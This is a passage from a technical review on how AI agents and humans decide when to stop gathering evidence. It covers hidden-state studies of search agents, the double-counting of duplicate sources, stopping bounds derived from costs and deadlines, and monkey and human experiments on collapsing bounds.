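Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, measured settling by comparing hidden states across repeated runs. They ran a search agent built on Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions, with a cap of 25 steps per run. Half the questions were easy yes-or-no comparisons, and half required several retrievals. At each step, they took the hidden state at the last token the agent had written and calculated its average similarity between pairs of runs on the same question. They called high similarity "representational commitment". They measured behavior by how much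 the number of steps varied among the ten runs, relative to its average.

Questions with more similar hidden states at the fourth step had less variable runs, with a correlation of −0.35. In the 25% of questions with the highest similarity, step counts varied about a quarter as much as in the 25% with the lowest. The fourth step was picked from a search over 55 combinations of step and layer, but the result held after correcting for that search. The same pattern appeared in two other models, and in Llama on a second set of questions.

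Similarity in the retrieved text explains much of this pattern, since runs that retrieve similar text should have similar hidden states and behave alike. Mehta and Datta tested this. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variability of the runs better than the hidden states did (correlation −0.63), and once they controlled for it, the hidden states predicted nothing further. The association was also confined to the easy questions, with a correlation of −0.02 on the hard ones.

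Similarity also did not indicate whether the agent was right. It averaged 0.90 on questions that the agent nearly always answered correctly and 0.93 on questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that chance could easily produce. Classifiers trained on the hidden states of single runs predicted whether a run had succeeded no better than guessing. This test was hard because the agent was either right in all ten runs or wrong in all ten for 87 of the 100 questions.

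Shared text alone can also raise the similarity of hidden states without making runs more consistent. In an experiment with prompts, the researchers added either an instruction to commit to a strategy or a neutral passage of the same length at the third step. The neutral passage raised similarity from 0.92 to 0.98, yet the runs became, if anything, more variable. The instruction to commit raised similarity to 0.995 and reduced variability by 28 per cent relative to the neutral passage. Relative to the ordinary agent, the reduction was 15 per cent and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and accuracy did not improve.

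The measure is useful in practice because three partial runs were enough to predict fairly well which questions would produce variable behavior. But it is a poor decision variable, because it describes a set of runs rather than a single run and does not distinguish an agent that is close to submitting from one that is close to giving up. It also does not show whether the reasoning after the fourth step accumulates evidence, since agents that read the same paragraphs would end up in similar states whether or not they accumulated any. Evidence of premature commitment would require seeing an agent disregard evidence that should have changed its course, and the study did not observe this.

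Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, came closer to the mathematics of accumulation. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each sentence in about 9,800 pieces of reasoning, and modeled its movement as

dh = μ(h, Z) dt + B(h, Z) dW

This has the form of the drift-diffusion equation, but h is a list of thousands of numbers rather than a single total. The drift and the noise also depend on h and on which of several regimes, Z, the model is in. To make the problem manageable, the researchers modeled the drift in 40 dimensions, which captured about half of the variation. A single linear rule explained 51 per cent of the variance in the next state. Allowing four regimes, which they interpreted as phases such as breaking a problem down or getting stuck in a loop, raised this to 68 per cent on new data.

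In one test, researchers inserted misinformation into a model's reasoning and, after each sentence, asked the model whether the false claim was true. The model's belief score tended either to stay near zero or to jump close to one and remain there. The fitted equations predicted with 85 to 88 per cent accuracy which would happen. The belief score is a single number with a clear direction, so it could serve as a decision variable.

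The model's equations include no bound that ends the reasoning, and the misinformation test measured the belief over roughly 50 sentences regardless of its level. A belief that jumps to one and stays there has reached a stable state, which is different from crossing a threshold that triggers an action. Equations of this form fit many quantities that change partly predictably and partly at random, including share prices, so evidence for a bound would have to come from runs that end at different times but at about the same level of belief.

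### Checking from outside

An outside verifier, such as a test suite, a second language model or a few lines of code, judges the evidence without asking the agent. Zhang and colleagues wrote a detector that labelled a result useless if fewer than a quarter of the question's content words appeared in its first 400 characters. Its accuracy, averaged over useful and useless results, was 77 per cent, and the forced-answer rule worked about as well with the detector as with the agents' own judgments. Such a crude test would probably do worse when a source returns the right page with the important sentence missing, whereas the agents still judged 76 to 97 per cent of those results useless.

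Using a verifier relies on it and the agent making different mistakes, which is doubtful if the same language model plays both roles. A verifier also measures the evidence that was available, whereas a descriptive model of stopping needs the evidence that the agent took in. If an agent skips the line of a log that records a failure, the verifier's total falls but the agent's does not. The verifier is therefore suited to judging whether a stop was justified, while explaining why the agent stopped requires the agent's own judgments. The gap between the two totals shows which stops came from misreading the evidence.

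### Counting the same evidence twice

Even if an agent measures each result accurately, its total will be wrong if it treats dependent results as independent. Suppose an agent starts with even odds that a claim is true, and submits the claim once its confidence reaches 95 per cent, or odds of 19:1. It finds three web pages supporting the claim, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the pages are independent, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27:1, or 96 per cent, so the agent is right to stop. If all three repeat the same press release, the second and third add no evidence, and the odds are only 3:1, or 75 per cent. An agent that multiplies all three ratios anyway will stop with a one in four chance of being wrong, having calculated the chance as one in 28.

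Most cases lie in between. If the results are normally distributed and every pair has correlation ρ, the correct total for n results is the sum of their log likelihood ratios divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.5, three results of strength 3 give odds of 5.2:1, or 84 per cent. No matter how many more such results arrive, the odds never exceed the 9:1, or 90 per cent, that two independent results would give. A correct accumulator would therefore never reach the 95 per cent bound, while one that ignored the correlation would reach it at the third result.

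Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GraphEcho*, tested whether language models make this mistake. They wrote 800 fictional claims and linked each one to supporting and opposing studies in a network. A model might see one study through one route, the same study through five routes, or five different studies through one route each. The wording of the evidence was the same whether the five routes led to one study or to five.

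Qwen3-4B put the probability of a claim at 87.5 per cent after one route to one study. Five routes to that study raised it to 95.0 per cent, and five separate studies raised it to 95.4 per cent. The model treated repetition almost the same as new evidence, and repetition alone raised its average to the 95 per cent bound in the example above. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini became slightly less confident when the same study reappeared and more confident when the studies were distinct, while Qwen3-1.7B barely responded to either. Asking a model how many sources it has seen doesn't reliably show whether it makes this error, because Qwen3-8B reported five sources where there was one, even though its confidence fell.

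When the models explored the network themselves, with a limit of six moves, all four used a larger share of their moves on studies they had already seen if there were extra routes to one supporting study. The share rose by 6 to 39 percentage points. Telling Qwen3-4B to count distinct sources did not help. Merging duplicate routes before passing them to the model raised its accuracy from 43 to 83 per cent, which suggests that the harness should remove duplicates before the evidence is added up.

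Repeated results can also make the evidence for giving up look stronger than it is. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, agents that retrieved a helpful paragraph again called it useful only 3 to 17 per cent of the time, which is sensible because the second copy added nothing. But if a counter treats every useless result as evidence that the source has nothing to offer, an agent's repeated queries would count against a working source. The counter should skip repeated results or record them separately as evidence about the queries.

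Even after duplicates are removed, no running total can determine on its own when an agent should stop. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that has found one study for a claim and one against it. In one of their networks, those are the only two studies, so the agent should stop and report that the evidence is mixed. In another, four more supporting studies remain unread, and the right verdict is that the evidence supports the claim. The decision variable is zero in both cases. Whether the agent should stop depends on what it could still find and how much effort that would take.

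## Deriving the stopping bound from costs and deadlines

An agent should take another step if the expected gain exceeds the step's cost. Both must be in the same unit, and the probability of success is a convenient one. A cost of 0.03 per search then means that whoever pays for the search would accept a success rate three percentage points lower to avoid it. *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making* sets up the same problem for someone choosing lunch from a menu, who tries to maximize the expected reward minus a fixed cost per second of deliberation.

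The rule is based on future steps, so ten completed searches should affect the decision to make an eleventh only through what they revealed about its chances of success. The expected gain can be hard to calculate because it also includes anything the next step makes possible later.

### A search tool that may be dead

Suppose an agent has a question to answer and a search tool that is equally likely to be working or dead. A working tool returns a useful result with probability 0.6, and a dead one never does. The agent answers correctly with probability 0.2 from memory alone and 0.8 once it has a useful result. Further useful results don't raise this probability.

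A working tool returns n useless results in a row with probability 0.4ⁿ, while a dead tool is certain to. Because the two states were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(working after n useless results) = 0.4ⁿ / (1 + 0.4ⁿ)

The next search helps only if the tool works and returns a useful result. A working tool returns a useful result with probability 0.6, and that result raises the chance of success by 0.6. The search's expected gain is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 times the probability that the tool works.

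| Useless results so far | Probability that the tool works | Expected gain from the next search | Log odds that the tool works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.180 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.103 | −0.92 |
| 2 | 0.138 | 0.050 | −1.83 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.022 | −2.75 |

If each search costs 0.03, only the first three are worth making, so the agent should stop after three useless results and answer from memory. It never needs to look more than one search ahead. A useful result ends the search and a useless one makes the next search worth even less, so a search that isn't worth its cost can't lead to one that is.

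An agent that follows this rule answers correctly 48 per cent of the time and makes 2.3 searches on average. If it kept searching until it had a useful result or had made eight searches, it would answer correctly 50 per cent of the time and make 4.8 searches on average. The extra searches would add 0.019 to its chance of answering correctly and cost 0.077.

The same rule can be written as a bound on accumulated evidence. Each useless result adds log 0.4, or −0.92, to the log odds that the tool works. (The signs are the reverse of those in the earlier example of Wald's test, which added up evidence that the source was dead.) The next search is worth its cost when 0.36 times the probability that the tool works equals 0.03. This gives a probability of 1/12, so the bound is at log odds of −2.40. The log odds are −1.83 after two useless results, still above the bound, and −2.75 after three, below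 it.

For any cost c below 0.36, the bound lies at log [c / (0.36 − c)]. This formula does not depend on the number of searches already made, so a constant cost gives a constant bound. If the first search costs 0.03, the second 0.06 and the third 0.09, the bound moves from −2.40 to −1.61 to −1.10, and the agent should quit after two useless results. This is a collapsing bound, one that moves closer to the starting point with each search. Rising costs are realistic for agents whose harness resends the whole conversation at every step.

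We can't tell which kind of bound the agent has from seeing it quit after two useless results, because a constant cost of 0.06, which keeps the bound at −1.61 throughout, also makes it quit after two. In this example, all runs still going at a given step have seen the same evidence, so the effects of time and evidence can't be separated.

Real tool calls also vary in cost, and the agent often learns the cost only when the result arrives. *On Cost-Aware Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Random Costs and Action Cancellation* (Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz, 2025) shows that the trade-off between cost and error is then the same as if every action had its average cost. Planning with average costs is therefore good enough, unless the agent can see a cost building up and cancel the call.

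Even when a step costs no money, the agent loses the chance to spend it on another task. An agent that works through a queue and averages one success every 15 steps gives up about 0.067 of a success with each step. At that rate, it should quit after two useless results from the dead tool.

### Working backward from a deadline

Looking one step ahead is not always enough. Suppose an agent must decide whether its patch works, and the patch is equally likely to work or not. Its only evidence comes from a check that gives the right verdict 60 per cent of the time, independently on each run, and each run costs 0.01. The accumulated evidence is the lead, the number of verdicts on one side minus the number on the other.

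If the lead is one, a single further check cannot improve the agent's answer. A verdict that agrees with the lead leaves the answer unchanged, and one that disagrees produces a tie, which makes the original answer as good as the other. But another check after a tie could lead the agent to a better answer, so the value of the next check depends on how many the agent has left.

Backward induction starts at the deadline, when no checks are left and the agent must answer. With one check left, checking at a tie raises the chance of a correct answer from 50 to 60 per cent, which is worth 0.10 minus the cost of 0.01, or 0.09. At a lead of one, the check is worth nothing, so the agent should answer. With two checks left and a lead of one, the next verdict produces a tie with probability 0.48, and the last check is then worth 0.09. The expected gain is 0.48 × 0.09 = 0.043, which is more than the check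 costs, so the agent should continue. Repeating the calculation for three checks left, then four and so on, gives the whole policy.

| Checks left | Lead at which to stop | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 4 | 84% |
| 3 to 9 | 3 | 77% |
| 2 | 2 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

In general, if V(g, t) is the value of being at step t with belief g and acting as well as possible from then on,

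V(g, t) = max { value of stopping now, average of V(g′, t + 1) − cost of the step }

where g′ is the belief after the next result. Computers solve this equation, known as Bellman's equation, by filling in a table from the last step to the first.

The cost of a check stays constant in this example, so the deadline alone makes the bound fall. Without a deadline, the agent should always wait for a lead of four. A deadline would not change the bound for the dead search tool, because a useful search result is valuable immediately and needs no follow-up. A limit on steps therefore lowers the bound only when part of a step's value comes from later steps.

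Frazier and Yu (2008), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, extend the result to a deadline that the decision-maker knows only as a probability distribution. They prove that the range of beliefs where continuing is best never widens over time. In their simulations, with observations that favor the right answer 55 per cent of the time and an average deadline of 40 steps, greater uncertainty about the deadline made the bounds fall sooner, and a higher cost of time moved them closer together.

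One condition of the proof is that missing the deadline is at least as bad as guessing. This may not hold for agents when a benchmark scores unfinished work. If the penalty for missing the deadline is small, an undecided agent may do better to let time run out than to commit to an answer, and the best bound can widen.

The other condition is that the risk of being cut off soon never falls as a run goes on. It fails if, say, half of all runs have a limit of 20 steps and the rest have a limit of 200. An agent that reaches step 21 must have the longer limit, so it has plenty of time and can require more evidence again.

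Frazier and Yu also state that the bounds must eventually meet if the deadline is certain to arrive. But their proof assumes that the risk per step approaches 100 per cent, which is not true if, for example, a server has a 1 per cent chance of crashing at every step. The agent then faces the same problem at every step it reaches, so its best bound is constant.

### When searching is free

Suppose that searching with the possibly dead tool carries no penalty, and the agent knows that it has eight actions, one of which it needs for its answer. After six useless results, the tool has only a 0.4 per cent chance of working, but one more search is still worth about 0.0015. The agent should therefore search seven times and answer with its last action. This gives it a success rate of 50 per cent, compared with 48 per cent if it quits after three searches.

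The agent in such a run could know that the source is almost certainly dead and still be right to continue, though an observer might conclude that it can't tell. The agents that Zhang and colleagues told about their budget typically waited like this when a source was failing, and the timing alone does not show that they judged badly. A user who pays for the searches can reasonably call the run wasteful, but the instructions may be at fault for never mentioning the cost.

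Letting the deadline pass without answering, however, gives up the 0.2 chance of being right from memory, so it is a mistake whatever the cost per search if the agent knows about the deadline and the penalty. Haiku's instructions mentioned neither. If searches are free and there is no deadline, another search always has some value, so an agent that followed the rule literally would never answer. The standard for good stopping therefore needs a cost, a deadline or a risk of interruption.

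An agent that only suspects a limit can treat the risk as a cost. Suppose each further search carries a 15 per cent chance that the run ends before the agent can answer. Answering now succeeds with probability 0.2, while searching once more and then answering succeeds with probability 0.85 × (0.2 + expected gain). Searching is better only if the expected gain exceeds 0.035, so the agent should answer after three useless results even though searches have no direct cost.

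Evaluators need to set the cost of each step before they look at how the agent behaves, because a cost chosen afterwards can make nearly any agent look rational. *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) shows that if the cost may vary with time in any way, optimal stopping can account for almost any pattern of choices and decision times.

### When the difficulty is unknown

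The dead tool is an extreme case of a task of unknown difficulty, since the search is either fairly easy or hopeless. The three useless results provide no evidence about the answer to the question. If an analyst tracked only evidence about the answer, the total would be zero when the agent stopped, as though the bound had collapsed completely. If the analyst tracked evidence about the tool instead, the same behavior would show a constant bound at −2.40. Whether a bound appears to collapse therefore depends partly on which evidence the analyst counts.

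Less extreme mixtures of difficulty have a similar effect. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, used backward induction to find the best policy for a drift-diffusion process whose drift the decision-maker does not know. If evidence strength is the same in every trial and time has a constant cost, the decision-maker should always stop at the same level of confidence. If evidence strength varies between trials, that level should fall toward 50 per cent as a trial goes on, even at a constant cost. It falls faster when the trials are harder on average or when the cost of time rises.

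The reason is that time itself carries information. If the drift varies between trials according to a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ², and the noise has variance 1 per unit of time, the confidence at total x and time t is

Confidence = Φ( x / √(t + 1/σ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, a total of 3 means 93 per cent confidence at time 3 but only 69 per cent at time 35. Strong evidence would have moved the total much further by then, so a small total at a late time suggests that the evidence is weak. Waiting for more of it is then unlikely to be worth the cost. If the decision-maker knew the strength of the evidence, the same total would mean the same confidence at any time.

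The bound on the evidence can rise even while the required confidence falls, because under the formula, holding confidence constant would require ever more evidence as time passes. Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017) found this in some mixtures of tasks in *Time-varying decision boundaries*. They modeled a decision-maker who watches a series of up or down movements, decides which direction is more likely, and then waits for the time 150 observations would take before starting the next task. The only penalty for observing longer is that it leaves less time for later tasks.

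When the evidence in every task moved toward the correct answer 70 per cent of the time, the best policy was always to stop at a lead of five. When half the tasks were pure chance instead, the bound started at four and fell to zero by the 44th observation. Replacing the pure-chance tasks with 60 per cent tasks kept the bound at five for at least the first 50 observations. When 60 per cent tasks were mixed with 95 per cent tasks, the bound started at four and rose to six.

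Malhotra and colleagues explain that a long wait makes it more likely that the task is hard, so the bound moves toward the best level for hard tasks alone. That level is zero for a hopeless task, because waiting achieves nothing. For a merely difficult task it can be higher than for an easy one, because a few observations settle an easy task. Mixed difficulty therefore justifies a collapsing bound for an agent only if some of its tasks are nearly impossible. Dead tools, missing permissions and contradictory instructions create such tasks, but a set of coding problems that are all solvable with enough work might not include any.

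Malhotra and colleagues also let the decision-maker pass on a task and move to the next one after a shorter delay. If all tasks were equally hard, passing was never worthwhile, since the next task would need just as much evidence. With the mixture of informative and hopeless tasks and a passing delay of only 20 observations, it was best to pass after a fairly long wait that had produced little or no lead. With a delay of 40, passing was never best. The give-up bound derived here depends on elapsed time as well as evidence. It suggests that an agent has good reason to abandon a task when handing it back causes little delay and the next task will probably be easier.

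Fudenberg and colleagues study choices in which difficulty and importance go together. Their decision-maker picks one of two options without knowing how much better one is than the other, and a smaller difference in value also produces weaker evidence. If the size of the difference is known, the best bound is constant. If the decision-maker's prior beliefs about the two values are normal distributions, the bound falls to zero, and at late times it is approximately

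b(t) = 1 / [ 2c (1/σ₀² + t/α²) ]

Here c is the cost per unit of time, σ₀² is the variance of the prior beliefs and α measures the noise in the evidence. The bound is higher when more could be at stake. For example, Fudenberg and colleagues say that choosing between two houses deserves more deliberation than choosing between two lunches, even if the difference in value turns out to be the same. The estimated difference in value at which the decision-maker should stop always falls steadily toward zero, but the exact bound on the evidence total may not fall steadily as it approaches zero.

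This bound falls for two reasons. New evidence changes beliefs less as it accumulates, and a long period of indecision suggests that the options are about equally good. *Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making* (Bhui, 2019) illustrates the second reason with an employer choosing between two candidates. If the candidates are almost equally good, long deliberation gains little, because choosing the wrong one does little harm.

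This reasoning suits an agent choosing between two software libraries that would both do the job, but not one deciding whether a patch is correct, because a bug that is hard to detect can still be serious. Fudenberg and colleagues point to earlier work on the case where only the strength of the evidence is unknown and the stakes are fixed. In that case the bound also falls to zero, but more slowly, as 1/√t rather than 1/t.

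A mixture of difficulties also complicates the most obvious test for a collapsing bound, which is whether later decisions are less accurate. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, for repeated attempts at a single problem, later decisions are less accurate if and only if the bound falls. But in data pooled across problems of varying difficulty, accuracy can fall with time even if the bound is constant, because the late decisions come mostly from the hard problems. So if an agent's longest runs are its least successful, that doesn't establish that its bound collapses.

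### Urgency signals

A decision-maker can also keep its bound fixed at a and add an urgency signal, u(t). In a race between submitting and giving up, the run then ends when either total plus the urgency signal reaches a. The condition x + u(t) ≥ a is the same as x ≥ a − u(t), so adding the signal to both totals has the same effect as lowering both bounds by u(t). We therefore cannot tell the two mechanisms apart from the agent's choices and stopping times.

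With a single total and two bounds, adding urgency to the total would push it toward one bound and away from the other. To match a symmetric collapse, the urgency signal u(t) has to bring both outcomes closer, so that the run ends when |x| ≥ a − u(t). Drugowitsch and colleagues describe such a signal, shared by competing accumulators, as approximately equivalent to collapsing bounds. An agent's two endings can differ in urgency. For example, an approaching deadline that penalizes unanswered questions might lower the done bound without moving the give-up bound.

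Unlike a collapsing-bound model, an urgency-gating model keeps the bound fixed and multiplies the incoming evidence by an urgency signal, as *Of monkeys and men* (Boehm, Hawkins and colleagues, 2015) describes. This also magnifies momentary fluctuations in the evidence. In the model's purest form, the decision depends on recent evidence rather than a running total. The example below compares two runs with the same evidence in a different order. The collapsing-bound agent stops when its total reaches the bound in the third row. The urgency-gating agent multiplies its latest result by the step number and stops when the product reaches 8.

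| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, early evidence (2, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total, late evidence (0, 0, 2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Collapsing bound on the total | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Latest result × step, early evidence | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Latest result × step, late evidence | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 |

The collapsing-bound agent stops at the fourth step in both runs. The urgency-gating agent stops at the fourth step only when the evidence comes late, because by that step it has forgotten the early results. The forgetting matters more than the multiplication, because an agent that multiplied its whole total by the step number would stop when the total reached 8 divided by the step number, which is another collapsing bound.

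Models can also fall between evidence accumulation and urgency gating. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt and Australian researchers collaborate to solve decades long debate* (2020) describes a generalized model that places the two on a continuum, so researchers can measure the strength of each. An agent whose harness drops old results from the conversation could rely on recent evidence without any urgency.

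## What experiments on people and animals show about falling bounds

In theory, a decision-maker should lower its bound if a deadline is approaching, if the penalty for waiting is growing, or if some of its tasks are hopeless. Researchers disagree about whether monkeys and people do this. The best evidence for a falling bound comes from recordings of monkeys' neurons. Most of the evidence against it comes from fitting competing models to choices and response times, where a constant bound often fits at least as well as a falling one.

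### A signal that rises with time

Hanks, Kiani and Shadlen (2014), in *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP*, trained two rhesus monkeys to judge which way a cloud of flickering dots was moving and to answer with an eye movement whenever they were ready. The share of dots that moved together varied at random between trials, from none to 51 per cent. To encourage speed, they rewarded correct answers immediately. To encourage accuracy, they held the reward back until 600 to 800 milliseconds after the dots appeared, so the monkey gained nothing by answering very quickly. Each regime lasted many daily sessions.

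Under the accuracy regime, the monkeys took about 170 milliseconds longer on average and made fewer errors. A model with constant bounds accounted for this by a change in how much evidence the monkeys required. The distance from the starting point to the bound was 43 per cent shorter under the speed regime, though it was 58 per cent shorter for one monkey and 23 per cent for the other.

The researchers also recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, 35 in each regime. Just before the monkeys answered, the neurons reached about the same firing rate in both regimes. If the monkeys had sped up by lowering a threshold on firing rates, the rate should have been lower before the faster answers. Hanks and colleagues then averaged the firing over all motion strengths and both directions, which cancels out the evidence. The remaining signal rose with time in both regimes and was higher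 in the speed regime. Since this signal pushes the totals for both answers toward the same threshold, it has the same effect as a falling bound.

They then put the measured signal into an accumulation model as the only difference between the regimes. The model closely reproduced both monkeys' accuracy and average response times. The rising part of the signal mattered more than its starting level. A model with only the rising part scored 124 for one monkey and 174 for the other (lower scores mean a better fit), compared with 664 and 340 for a model with only the starting level.

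This comparison does not rule out a constant bound, because the starting-level model was restricted to bounds derived from the neural recordings. The standard model, which allowed a different constant bound for each regime, also matched the accuracy and average times. The evidence for a falling bound therefore comes mainly from the neural signal, and the recordings cannot show that this signal causes decisions to end.

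The monkeys may also have learned a policy suited to this experiment. In about a sixth of the trials, the dots had no overall direction, and the researchers rewarded a random half of these trials. Malhotra and colleagues calculated that a falling bound is best for such a mixture of informative and hopeless trials.

There is some evidence of a similar signal in people. Timing Forum's *Time-dependency in perceptual decision-making* describes a 2016 study by Murphy and colleagues that found signs of urgency in behavior and electrical recordings.

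### Comparing models of behavior

A falling bound should also shorten the long tail of slow responses that a constant bound produces, because it ends the slowest decisions sooner. In *Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making*, Hawkins, Forstmann and colleagues (2015) looked for such differences by fitting models with constant and falling bounds to data from people and monkeys on three kinds of task. They compared the models using statistical criteria and found that, overall, the data favored constant bounds.

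Boehm and colleagues, several of whom worked on that analysis, report that falling bounds were more likely after extensive practice or when the experimenter delayed the reward. The monkeys that Hanks and colleagues studied had practiced extensively and, in the accuracy regime, received delayed rewards. Their neural signal is therefore compatible with a general preference for constant bounds in less practiced subjects.

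Malhotra and colleagues describe a second analysis, by Voskuilen and colleagues, in which constant bounds did better in five of six experiments. Four of the six asked people to judge quantities and two asked them to judge motion. Malhotra and colleagues urge caution in interpreting both analyses because most of the experiments mixed several levels of difficulty, and the best bound falls appreciably only when some decisions are extremely hard. In one experiment that both analyses used, motion strength had six levels, including 5, 10 and 15 per cent. If even the hardest level was informative enough to be worth watching, people had little reason to lower their bounds. People who keep a constant bound in such an experiment might still lower it on hopeless tasks.

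Smith and Ratcliff (2021), in *Modeling evidence accumulation decision processes using integral equations*, fitted models to data from three kinds of experiment in which the stimulus either stayed the same or changed during a trial. Their standard model had constant bounds and let the strength of the evidence vary between trials, which, like falling bounds, can make slow decisions less accurate. This model performed best when the stimulus stayed the same, but models with falling bounds or urgency did about as well when it changed.

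Smith and Ratcliff attributed the good performance of the time-varying models to their flexibility. A model whose bound can take many shapes can fit noise in the data as well as real effects. The models' success was therefore weaker evidence than if they had explained particular experimental effects. This undermines one argument for falling bounds, but a tie between models does not show that the bounds were constant.

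People seem to lower their bounds in at least some tasks where theory predicts they should. Bhui ran an experiment in which he controlled how much better one option was than the other, to match the theory's conditions. A falling bound fitted most participants better than a constant one, even though the constant bound already explained their average response times and accuracy well. Some monkeys also show the pattern outside dot-motion tasks. In *Dissociation between area TE and rhinal cortex in accuracy vs. speed*, models with falling bounds better explained how monkeys sorted images into categories. Monkeys usually complete thousands of trials before and during such experiments, so differences between species are difficult to separate from effects of practice.

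### When the evidence changes during a decision

Supporters of urgency gating argue that people rely on current evidence and growing urgency rather than on a running total. Ferrucci, Genovesio and Marcos (2021) tested this idea with 15 people in *The importance of urgency in decision making based on dynamic information*. Fifteen tokens jumped one by one from a central circle to a circle on the left or right, and participants could guess at any point which side would end up with more. The tokens stayed visible after they jumped in some blocks but soon disappeared in others, where participants had to remember them.

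The most informative trials came in two types. In one, the early tokens favored the side that would eventually win, and in the other, they favored the losing side. In both types, the next few tokens cancelled out the early lead, and the later tokens were similar. The accumulation model in the study predicts slower decisions after a misleading start, whereas urgency gating predicts no difference if nothing is forgotten.

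When tokens stayed visible, participants took 1.81 seconds to decide after a misleading start and 1.85 seconds after a helpful one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When tokens disappeared, participants were faster after a misleading start, taking 1.65 seconds compared with 1.83. The urgency-gating model reproduced this pattern once the researchers let memories of the tokens fade, but the accumulation model did not. The urgency-gating model also came closer to the average decision times. With visible tokens, for example, it missed the average for correct answers by 51 milliseconds, compared with 135 for the accumulation model.

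These results are weaker evidence against accumulation than they first appear. The tokens stay on the screen, so a participant can see the running total at a glance. The accumulation model predicts a delay after a misleading start only if it counts the early lead again at every moment the lead lasts. A participant who counted each token once would have a total of zero in both types of trial once the early tokens had cancelled out, and would then take equally long in both, whether the bound was constant or falling. Forgetting could explain the other result. Participants would forget the earliest tokens most, so after a misleading start they would lose more of the evidence for the wrong side.

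Other comparisons point toward accumulation. *The computations that support simple decision-making* (Evans, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017) found that both the broad patterns and the finer details of the data contradicted the idea that people use only the most recent evidence. Smith and Ratcliff also found little support for that idea. The experiment by Ferrucci and colleagues is good evidence against one version of accumulation in one task, but it cannot show whether people apply a falling bound to the number of tokens.

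### Measuring the bound directly

In most of these experiments the running total is hidden, so researchers have to infer the bound from many decisions. Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026), in *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, avoided this by showing the total on the screen. Participants watched a pigeon wander left and right between two piles of seeds, at five steps per second, and pressed a key to say which pile it was heading for. The pigeon's position was the decision variable, so the researchers could measure the bound for each decision after correcting for the time it takes to press a key. Three groups of 60 people did the task online, each group with a different version.

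In a block where the pigeon's tendency to move toward the correct side was weak, participants stopped at a nearly constant distance from the center. The distance fell by about a hundredth of a standard deviation per step, or about a fifth of a standard deviation over 20 steps. The researchers excluded decisions of one or two steps from this estimate because many of them looked like quick guesses.

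Participants changed their bounds between blocks. Each block allowed 600 steps, so time spent on one decision left less for others. When a wrong answer cost four coins instead of nothing, the typical participant waited for the pigeon to move further before answering. Participants also set a higher bound in a block with weak evidence than in one with strong evidence. When weak and strong trials came in random order, however, they used about the same bound for both, and the bound fell no faster than in a block of uniform difficulty.

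In the third group, the strength of the evidence changed once during a trial, at a predictable time. Participants tended to move their bounds in the direction that would earn them more, although the correlations were modest (0.34 when the evidence became stronger and 0.26 when it became weaker). They could adjust a bound during a decision if they knew what to expect. The experiment cannot show whether they would do the same if they had to add up the evidence themselves, because the pigeon displayed the running total.

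### Choosing how much information to gather

An agent deciding whether to search again is like a person deciding whether to buy another piece of information. Boehm and colleagues describe older experiments in which participants could buy a limited number of pieces, each more expensive than the last. The best policy is to accept weaker evidence with each purchase, and participants broadly did so. These experiments changed the cost of information directly. Many later studies did not vary the rewards, even though they explained falling bounds as a way to maximize reward.

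Hauser, Moutoussis and colleagues (2017), in *Increased decision thresholds trigger extended information gathering across the compulsivity spectrum*, used a similar task to study indecision. They recruited 40 young adults without a psychiatric diagnosis. Half scored high on a questionnaire about obsessive and compulsive symptoms and half scored low, but the groups were similar in anxiety, depression and intelligence. In each game, participants saw 25 covered cards and had to decide which of two colors was more common. They could uncover as many cards as they wanted before answering.

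In the first ten games, participants could uncover cards without losing points, and they won 100 points for a correct answer or lost 100 for a wrong one. In the next ten, a correct answer earned 250 points minus 10 for every uncovered card, and a wrong answer still lost them 100. When uncovering cards didn't reduce the prize, the high-scoring group uncovered about five more per game than the other group and won about 170 more points in total. When it did, both groups uncovered fewer cards and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant.

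The researchers fitted a model in which each participant compares the value of answering now with the value of continuing, which is reduced by a private penalty for each card. Participants in both groups accepted a smaller lead as a game went on. Part of this fall comes from the task, since 13 cards of one color are enough to determine the answer. The rest comes from the private penalty, which stayed low at first and then rose steeply. The penalty rose later in the high-scoring group, so their bounds stayed high for longer.

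The falling bounds in this study come from simulations with the fitted model, and each participant supplied data from only 20 games. The data also cannot show whether the private cost depends on elapsed time, effort or the number of cards. For an agent, the equivalent problem would be to separate the effects of minutes, tokens and steps.

The extra cards helped the high-scoring group when drawing them carried no penalty, and its behavior was closer to the best possible policy. A person who stops early in that condition behaves as if there were a penalty. However, the high-scoring group won no more points per unit of time than the other group, so its advantage would have been smaller if total playing time had been limited.

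### Lower standards and leaving a patch

Solving a difficult problem is closer to an agent's work than judging dots or cards, because each step can build on earlier ones. In *The diminishing criterion model for metacognitive regulation of time investment* (2014), Rakefet Ackerman proposed that people lower their standards as they spend longer on such problems. Ackerman found that people were less confident in their slow answers than in their fast ones, even though their confidence ratings rose as they worked. If they had worked until reaching a fixed level of confidence, they would have been about equally confident in both. People were still less confident in their slow answers when they were allowed to answer "don't know".

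In Drugowitsch and colleagues' model, when difficulty varies, even a constant bound on evidence produces a decline in final confidence, so this decline does not by itself show that the bound fell.

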